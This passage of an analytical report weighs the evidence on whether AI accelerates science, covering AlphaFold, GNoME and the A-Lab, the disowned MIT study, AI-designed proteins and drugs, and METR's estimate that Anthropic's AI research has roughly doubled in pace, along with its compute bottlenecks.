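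The effect does not clearly extend to drug discovery, where one of the first steps is to test whether small molecules bind to the target protein. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in such tests for the previously unsolved proteins in ChEMBL, a public database. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies leave much of this work unpublished, so they could have missed a moderate effect. There was room for an increase, since by one estimate they cite, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of these. Hill and Stein think the most likely obstacle is that nobody yet knows what most of the previously unsolved proteins do in disease. Finding out takes experiments on cells and animals.

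Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding how will they fuse* describes a separate study that also looked at patents and clinical articles. The study found benefits from work that built on AlphaFold2, but other recent advances in structural biology often had a similar impact. This counts against the acceleration claim, which requires AI to do more than other research tools. AlphaFold made one important step thousands of times cheaper, but several years later its clearest effect on other research is a shift of tens of per cent in what biologists study.

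### Millions of crystals

Materials science seemed to offer the same opportunity on a larger scale. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023), by Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described GNoME, a system that looks for new stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if it couldn't lower its energy by breaking down into other known compounds. GNoME generates candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts the energy of each one. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checks the promising candidates, and the results are used to train the network further.

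GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known compounds. About 381,000 remained stable when the researchers also compared the structures with one another. DeepMind likened the 2.2 million to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, and in 2026 Oettl still listed them as a proof of concept for AI-driven search.

On the same day, Szymanski and colleagues published *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*, about the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Robots there mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and X-rayed the product. Software proposed recipes based on past publications, interpreted the X-ray patterns and chose a new recipe when the first one failed. The researchers reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

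Chemists soon criticised both papers. Leeman and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The most common problem was disorder. The computer might predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions, but in a real furnace the metals often mix at random over the same positions, forming a compound chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues thought this applied to about two thirds of the claimed successes. The A-Lab's leaders accepted that a person could analyse the data better, but said they had set out to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

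The solid-state chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Thousands of the entries contain scarce radioactive elements, which makes them impractical for uses such as batteries. Many others are close variants of familiar compounds. However, Merchant and colleagues had found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, so the calculations can identify crystals that can be made. But a crystal has no use until somebody measures a useful property, and the 2.2 million figure is only a count of crystals predicted to be stable.

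After the dispute, GNoME's predictions remain a large catalogue of candidates and the A-Lab remains a demonstration of automation, but the A-Lab's claim to have made new materials is in serious doubt. Neither paper reported a product. The "800 years" figure therefore measures how much faster a computer can list crystals. If chemists were never short of crystals to try, a longer list saves them almost no time, and Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism suggests that a shorter, better list would have been more useful.

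### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a paper seemed to show what happens when a company gives an AI tool to its own scientists, which neither GNoME nor the A-Lab could show. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that a large American company had introduced such a tool to 1,018 materials scientists, one group of teams at a time. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and the number of new product prototypes rose by 17 per cent.

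The study attracted wide interest because the staggered introduction looked almost like an experiment and the results ran from discovery to product. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor publicly praised it, and the *Wall Street Journal* and *Nature* covered it. Researchers began citing it as the best evidence that AI speeds up invention. Baily and colleagues were among those who later had to remove the citation.

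In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials industry raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked that the paper be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal that was considering it, and said that the author was no longer at MIT. It gave no details of its findings, citing student privacy.

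The 44 per cent figure is therefore not evidence for or against the claim, and older articles and slide decks that cite it have to be judged on their other evidence. The numbers were very plausible, because someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect gains to shrink between discovery and product, but readers couldn't check them because the company was anonymous. Hill and Stein's estimates are less exciting, but they come from public databases, so other economists can download the data and test them.

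### Designing proteins to order

Some laboratory results from 2026 are much easier to check. Protein designers often try to make a *binder*, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, for instance to block a signal that a tumour relies on. Researchers order the designed proteins from a supplier, mix them with the target and measure which ones stick.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. General-purpose models did the design work, previously a job for specialised biology models, by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), states that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and that specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped to choose which designs to test. It also reports that 35 of the 322 designs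 tested in the laboratory, or 10.9 per cent, bound their targets.

In a second round, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins). Of the redesigned sequences, 128 of 182 nanobodies (70 per cent) and 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66 per cent) still bound the target. These rates are far higher than in the first round, but the models started from proteins that already worked.

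Specialised tools still have an edge in designing binders from scratch. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised tool, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports 36 to 88 per cent for small binders designed with models from the research institute Biohub, and 15 to 29 per cent for designs derived from antibodies. These teams worked on different targets, some much harder than others, so the percentages are a poor basis for ranking the tools. General models can also use the specialised tools. In another test, two Claude models researched each target, installed open-source design programs and ran them for a day or two, without human input into any design decision. Two contract laboratories made the proteins, and 27 per cent of them bound.

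Once more than a few per cent of designs bind, raising the success rate further saves money and gives a team more binders to choose from, but it hardly changes how soon the team has one. If each design has an independent 10.9 per cent chance of binding, a team has to test 20 of them to be 90 per cent sure of at least one success. At 27 per cent it has to test 8, and at 88 per cent it has to test 2. But a standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so a team can test 20 designs at once about as quickly as 2.

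The bigger time saving is in the design work. According to Biohub, the computer search for binders against its five targets took days instead of several months. In a laboratory test, Biohub's binders for one target, PD-L1, not only attached to it but also restored the signalling of immune cells, by blocking the same pathway as approved cancer drugs. The slow work starts after this, because a medicine also has to survive in the body, reach the right tissue and do more good than harm.

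### AI drugs in trials

The AI-discovered drugs now in trials were discovered with older AI. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, published in *Biopharma Dive* in July, Kelly Bilodeau (2026) found that few such drugs had reached clinical trials. Those that had tended to do better than other drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dose, but the advantage might not last into later phases. Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, identified with AI, never got past an early-stage trial.

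The most informative success so far is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, because AI helped both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a candidate ready for safety studies, which would normally take several years. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but it might not hold up in a larger trial because each group had so few patients.

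Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda acquired for $4 billion, is the closest to approval of the drugs with a claim to the AI label. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reports that it beat a rival drug that works on the same protein. This is the strongest clinical result for any drug in this group, because the trial compared it with an existing treatment, not just a placebo. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. According to the tracker, a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected early in 2027. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered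 or designed.

The early design step has become faster, perhaps by a factor of two or three at Insilico, but no approved product has come out sooner yet. The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI, because a drug whose development began with the AI of 2021 would hardly have had time to finish its trials. For now, research on where AI helps most is more useful. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites two studies of drug companies in which AI helped most with moderately novel drugs and in firms with enough expertise to recognise its false leads.

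### Years saved and failures avoided

Faster design has a limited effect on total development time when the other stages take longer. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years for design and 8 for safety studies, trials and review. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 8.4 years, which makes development 1.43 times faster. Instant design would make it only 1.5 times faster.

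Those 3.6 years would matter a great deal to patients, but there may be more room to reduce failures than to shorten the schedule, because most drugs that enter trials fail. According to the FDA's approximate figures, cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, 33 per cent from phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent from phase 3. The table shows how many of 100 drugs would pass each phase, using the midpoint of the phase 3 range.

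| | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 70 | 23 | 6 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 87 per cent | 87 | 29 | 8 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 66 per cent | 70 | 46 | 13 |

A company that starts 100 drugs in trials every year might get about 6 successes a year. Faster design would bring those successes forward by 3.6 years, but the company would still get about 6 a year unless it spent the savings on starting more drugs. If the phase 2 success rate doubled, it would get about 13 a year for as long as the improvement lasted. It would have to pay for twice as many phase 3 trials, but there would be fewer failures to pay for per successful drug. The phase 3 success rate is uncertain, but doubling the phase 2 rate would double the number of successes whatever the phase 3 rate is.

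Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1, which is the 87 per cent in the second row. In phase 2 they counted 4 out of 10. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 33 per cent chance of success, would have four or more successes over 40 per cent of the time, so the phase 2 result is no evidence that AI has raised the success rate.

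Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. A drug can fail it even if the molecule does exactly what its designers intended, because they may have picked a protein that doesn't drive the disease. Better design tools therefore won't do much for the phase 2 success rate, but better knowledge of disease might. Hill and Stein's findings offer some hope, because by 2024 papers on how proteins relate to disease were among those that had shifted most towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed. If that work leads to better targets, AlphaFold could do more for medicine by raising the success rate than by saving time, but this would take many years to show up in approvals.

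### Laboratories without people

One way to deal with slow testing is to automate it. In February 2026, OpenAI described an experiment in which its model GPT-5 ran tests in an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell parts, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each one produced, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent. People still prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and monitored them.

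This improves on the A-Lab in its measure of success, an amount of protein that an instrument reads directly. The A-Lab's software had to interpret X-ray patterns and seems to have often got them wrong. A laboratory can run unattended only as long as its software can detect failures. AlphaEvolve's evaluator met this requirement for computer code, but it is harder to meet with powders like those the A-Lab made.

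Automated laboratories save time in two ways. First, they run at night and at weekends. A technician works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a machine that runs continuously can do about four times as much at the same pace. Second, they can run many experiments at once, as Ginkgo's robots did, limited by how many machines somebody is willing to buy. Both help with work that is delayed by a shortage of people to do it. In Jones's terms, robots move tasks from the human share to the machine share.

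Laboratory robots don't help when the experiment itself takes time. Experiments on a mixture of cell parts produce results within hours, so GPT-5 could learn from each round before planning the next, over six rounds. A phase 3 trial takes one to four years, so six in a row would take 6 to 24 years, however many robots were available. Companies can run trials of different drugs at the same time, but not trials that depend on one another's results. Research on chemical reactions and fast-growing microbes therefore stands to gain the most from automation. Studies of ageing in animals and of chronic disease will stay slow until researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

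Some of the waiting comes from rules, which people can change without AI. Saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV, blocks an enzyme whose structure researchers first reported in 1989. The FDA approved it in 1995. Hill and Stein say the usual timeline of 10 to 15 years shrank to 6 because regulators had created faster reviews for AIDS drugs. That saved at least four years, slightly more than the saving from tenfold faster design in the example above.

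## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The inventor claim says that AI will do the research that produces better AI. A better microscope helps biologists but doesn't design the next microscope. Computers come a little closer, because engineers design new chips on them, but the engineers still decide what to build. If AI can do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and AI could keep getting better at invention with less and less help from people. Otherwise, AI is a research tool that improves only as fast as people can improve it. The strongest version of the claim therefore depends on whether AI can do AI research.

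### When a feedback loop speeds up

A version of the idea production function shows what recursive self-improvement requires:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

For AI research, the symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the quality of AI software, or how much research work the same chips can do with it. dA/dt is how fast *A* improves.
- *R* is research effort, from people and AI systems together.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.6.
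- φ (phi) is the same as in Jones's model, and is negative if each advance makes the next one harder.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives dA/dt = A^(λ+φ). Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is above 1, this rate rises as *A* grows. If the sum is 1, the rate stays constant. If it is lower, AI keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year.

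A fairly small difference in the exponents determines whether growth in *A* accelerates into an intelligence explosion or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes a year. If λ + φ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and the eleventh takes three months. If λ + φ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer, and the eleventh takes four years.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett report that earlier estimates for several kinds of software put the chance of this loop causing an explosion at about even, if progress needs only research effort. The equation makes the same assumption, since it has no term for the computing power that experiments use. It also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, *R* grows more slowly than *A*.

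### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most information about AI's role in AI research comes from AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models.

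METR published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they studied records of unreleased models but did not try the models.

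The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is larger than that interval, which Brinsa explains covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the other analysis understates Anthropic's earlier progress and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

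Taking all the evidence together, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result somebody can grade.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. On a simple reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, and would be at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these.

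Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

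The result is still much better evidence than a company's own announcement, because an outside group chose the methods and wrote the conclusions. The public index by itself supports only the weaker claim that Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks has probably sped up, perhaps only slightly.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold for extra precautions. In a public document in August, the company said that the factor was not yet 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had already passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

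### A new training method or a feedback loop

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts the blogger began in 2024, offers another explanation for the faster rise. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. OpenAI's scores on the public index then started to rise about twice as fast. Nobody attributed this to AI assistance, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

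This fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. A better training method would make the index rise along a steeper straight line. In a feedback loop, where AI's contribution keeps growing, the line should keep getting steeper, unless improvements become harder to find at the same rate.

About a year of data is too little to tell these apart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with a jump and no lasting change, but Anthropic's unreleased models are not. METR may have seen better evidence, but if so, it is redacted.

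### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second set of data comes from OpenAI. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each word or piece of a word, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and raising that probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.51.

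In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

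This change is more dramatic than the one at Anthropic, and loss has the advantage of not reaching a ceiling the way exam scores do. But the graph doesn't show that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, accumulated ordinary human work could explain most of the kink in the graph. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

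Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the sudden change in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in either of two broader capability indexes, Epoch's and METR's. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer. Until somebody confirms this, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but it shouldn't be used to measure the speed of AI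 research as a whole.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and didn't see the redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more training compute. Compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
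2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress goes with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. Labour must therefore rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times.

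Tenfold labour here means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. This speedup would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because large teams spend time coordinating.

The arithmetic in the first step is sound, but the answer depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent. If it is 70 per cent, and AI caused all of the doubling, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast as normal. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI alone would have to make algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast.

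Squaring then magnifies any error in the starting figure. With the same 70 and 80 per cent, a pace of 1.4 requires 2.1 times the labour, a pace of 2 requires 4.6 times, and a pace of 3 requires about 11 times. METR wouldn't be surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3, so its findings are compatible with anything from a doubling of researchers' output to a tenfold gain, even before Cotra's last step.

That last step depends on how quickly improvements in AI become harder to find, and Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. The method also attributes AI's whole effect to labour, though an AI that writes more efficient code or spots a faulty experiment before it runs also gets more research out of the same chips. Some of the acceleration could have come from this, in which case a smaller speedup in researchers' work would be enough to explain the total.

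Cotra cites supporting evidence from informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement between the two numbers would be reassuring if the polls were reliable.

### Polls, lines of code and a randomised trial

*Uplift* is how many times faster or more productive people become with AI than without it. Estimates for technical work vary enormously, partly because they measure different things and partly because AI improved between them:

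| What people measured | When | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time that experienced developers took over real tasks | February to June 2025 | About 20 per cent slower |
| Value of their work, in the judgement of 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as much |
| Speed of their work, in the judgement of the same people | February to April 2026 | 3 times as fast |
| Output, in the judgement of 130 research staff at Anthropic | March 2026 | 4 times as much |
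| Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic | April to June 2026 | 8 times as many |
| Speed at their own work, in the judgement of Anthropic staff | October 2026 | 12 times as fast |

METR found the slowdown in a randomised trial. Sixteen developers worked on open-source software, with AI allowed on a random selection of their tasks. The tools are now far out of date, so the trial is of little use for estimating today's uplift. It still shows that self-reports can be wrong, because the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down.

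METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but it didn't produce a reliable estimate. According to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused probably included the people who gained most from AI, which would make it look less useful than it was. The researchers also couldn't measure time accurately when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

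Surveys avoid these problems, but they depend on people's guesses about a world without AI. METR (2026), the survey of 349 workers, asked separately about speed and value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. METR's own employees, who know about the trial, reported less uplift than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

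Anthropic's staff have better tools than most of these people, so their uplift may well be higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the fourfold estimate plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more skeptical. If AI made staff four times as productive in every activity, the company should be equally happy to keep AI or to have employees who worked four times as fast without it, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely. The October figure of 12 is weaker still, since it comes from polls on Slack, a messaging service, where people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

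Code volume is a measure of the speed-up that doesn't rely on people's impressions. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May 2026, and that each engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company admits that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR calculated in July 2026 how much research output might increase if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they spent half of their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, research output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.83, in economists' standard Cobb-Douglas model.

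The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are poorer substitutes for each other, even though bottlenecks usually make a large difference. This is because researchers can shift their time. If extra code were of little use, they would spend fewer hours on coding, so code could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding extremely fast. That would have freed many hours for other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast, researchers now spend 17 per cent of their time on it, and research output rises 2.75 times. If the two kinds of work could not substitute for each other at all, code could at most have doubled, so an eightfold rise rules out that case, as long as the extra code is worth having.

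Kwa gives reasons to think the speedup may be smaller than the increase in code. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and in METR's early trial developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI. Adjusting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2 times. Researchers may also write some code because it has become easy or fun. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

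That is far below Cotra's 10, but the two estimates measure different things. Kwa's covers the spring of 2026 and leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa also uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research and development is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. With that exponent, doubling the pace requires a researcher uplift of only 3.5. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because it accounts for the share of progress that comes from training compute and for ideas getting harder to find. Most of this evidence fits an uplift of several times at Anthropic by late 2026. An uplift of 10 is possible, but the case for it depends on an uncertain calculation and an emoji poll.

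### What people still do

Even with a tenfold uplift from AI, people would still be involved in the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So far AI has mainly helped people do research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

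In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents take on a whole research project, looking for ways a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. It measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

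Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. The test shows that the models improved over five months at a skill the inventor claim requires. It doesn't show that AI has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

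### Experiments need computing power

Erdil and Barnett's main objection to an explosion is that thinking can't replace experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train models with it, and that takes chips. If AI supplies unlimited ideas but the number of chips stays the same, the ideas have to wait to be tested. The loop slows down until somebody builds more chips, which takes factories and electricity.

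How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use the elasticity of 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval found between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, Erdil and Barnett write, a loop that relied on software alone would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

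A simplified calculation shows how such a limit arises. Suppose that labour and computing power are equally important at the start and that computing power stays fixed. The table shows how many times as much labour it would take to speed up algorithmic progress:

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed, elasticity 1 | Labour needed, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 5.4 times |
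| 3 times | 9 times | 26 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | 196 times |
| 5 times | 25 times | More than 500,000 times |
| 6 times | 36 times | Impossible |

Cotra's calculation uses an elasticity of 1, at which more labour always helps. At an elasticity of 0.7, no amount of labour can speed up progress much more than fivefold. But for a twofold gain, the two columns are nearly the same.

METR's findings therefore don't refute Erdil and Barnett. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If algorithms at Anthropic are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, the company would be below the limit even with an elasticity of 0.7. A chip shortage would start to become noticeable as progress approached four or five times its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted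 METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to the limit.

METR's estimate is some evidence against much stronger bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5, which corresponds to Jones's median θ of −1, the same calculation gives a maximum speed-up of 2. If AI has more than doubled the speed of algorithmic progress through labour alone, the elasticity must be higher than 0.5, or labour must matter more than computing power.

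Manufacturing is also a doubtful guide to AI research. Researchers can often greatly reduce the computing an experiment needs, whereas a car factory can't redesign its presses to stamp a hundred times as many doors. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Code that specialists have already tuned surely has less room for improvement, but any speedup lets the same chips run more experiments.

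The supply of chips isn't fixed either. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year. This raises the limit, but it was already part of the normal pace of progress before AI began to help. Erdil and Barnett point out that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal but doesn't show how well labour could replace them.

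They also argued, when GPT-4.5 was a current model, that programming tools had already automated much of research without any dramatic acceleration. That argument now looks weaker for AI research, because METR has since measured an acceleration at Anthropic that it attributes mostly to AI. Their general warning still applies to Cotra's suggestion that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, because such an extrapolation assumes that computing power won't limit progress.

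### What this means for other technologies

None of these measurements shows that batteries, drugs or crops are improving faster. AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up because, like other software work, it happens almost entirely on computers, and AI researchers have early access to the best models and know how to use them.

Faster AI research brings better tools to other fields sooner. If AI progresses twice as fast for a year, a battery laboratory ends that year with tools it would otherwise have got a year later. But the laboratory still has to spend months charging and discharging its test cells.

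## Comparing faster invention with the automation of ordinary work

AI could speed up invention and still change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, such as answering customers, keeping accounts and driving lorries. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They deny that research would be AI's most valuable use, but accept that a technology that automated only research would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth.

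### Where past growth came from

Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett ask how much of this came from research, starting with estimates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Research paid for by private firms | 0.2 | About a tenth |
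| Research paid for by government | 0.2 | About a tenth |
| Other gains in total factor productivity, such as better management and learning on the job | 0.4 | About a fifth |
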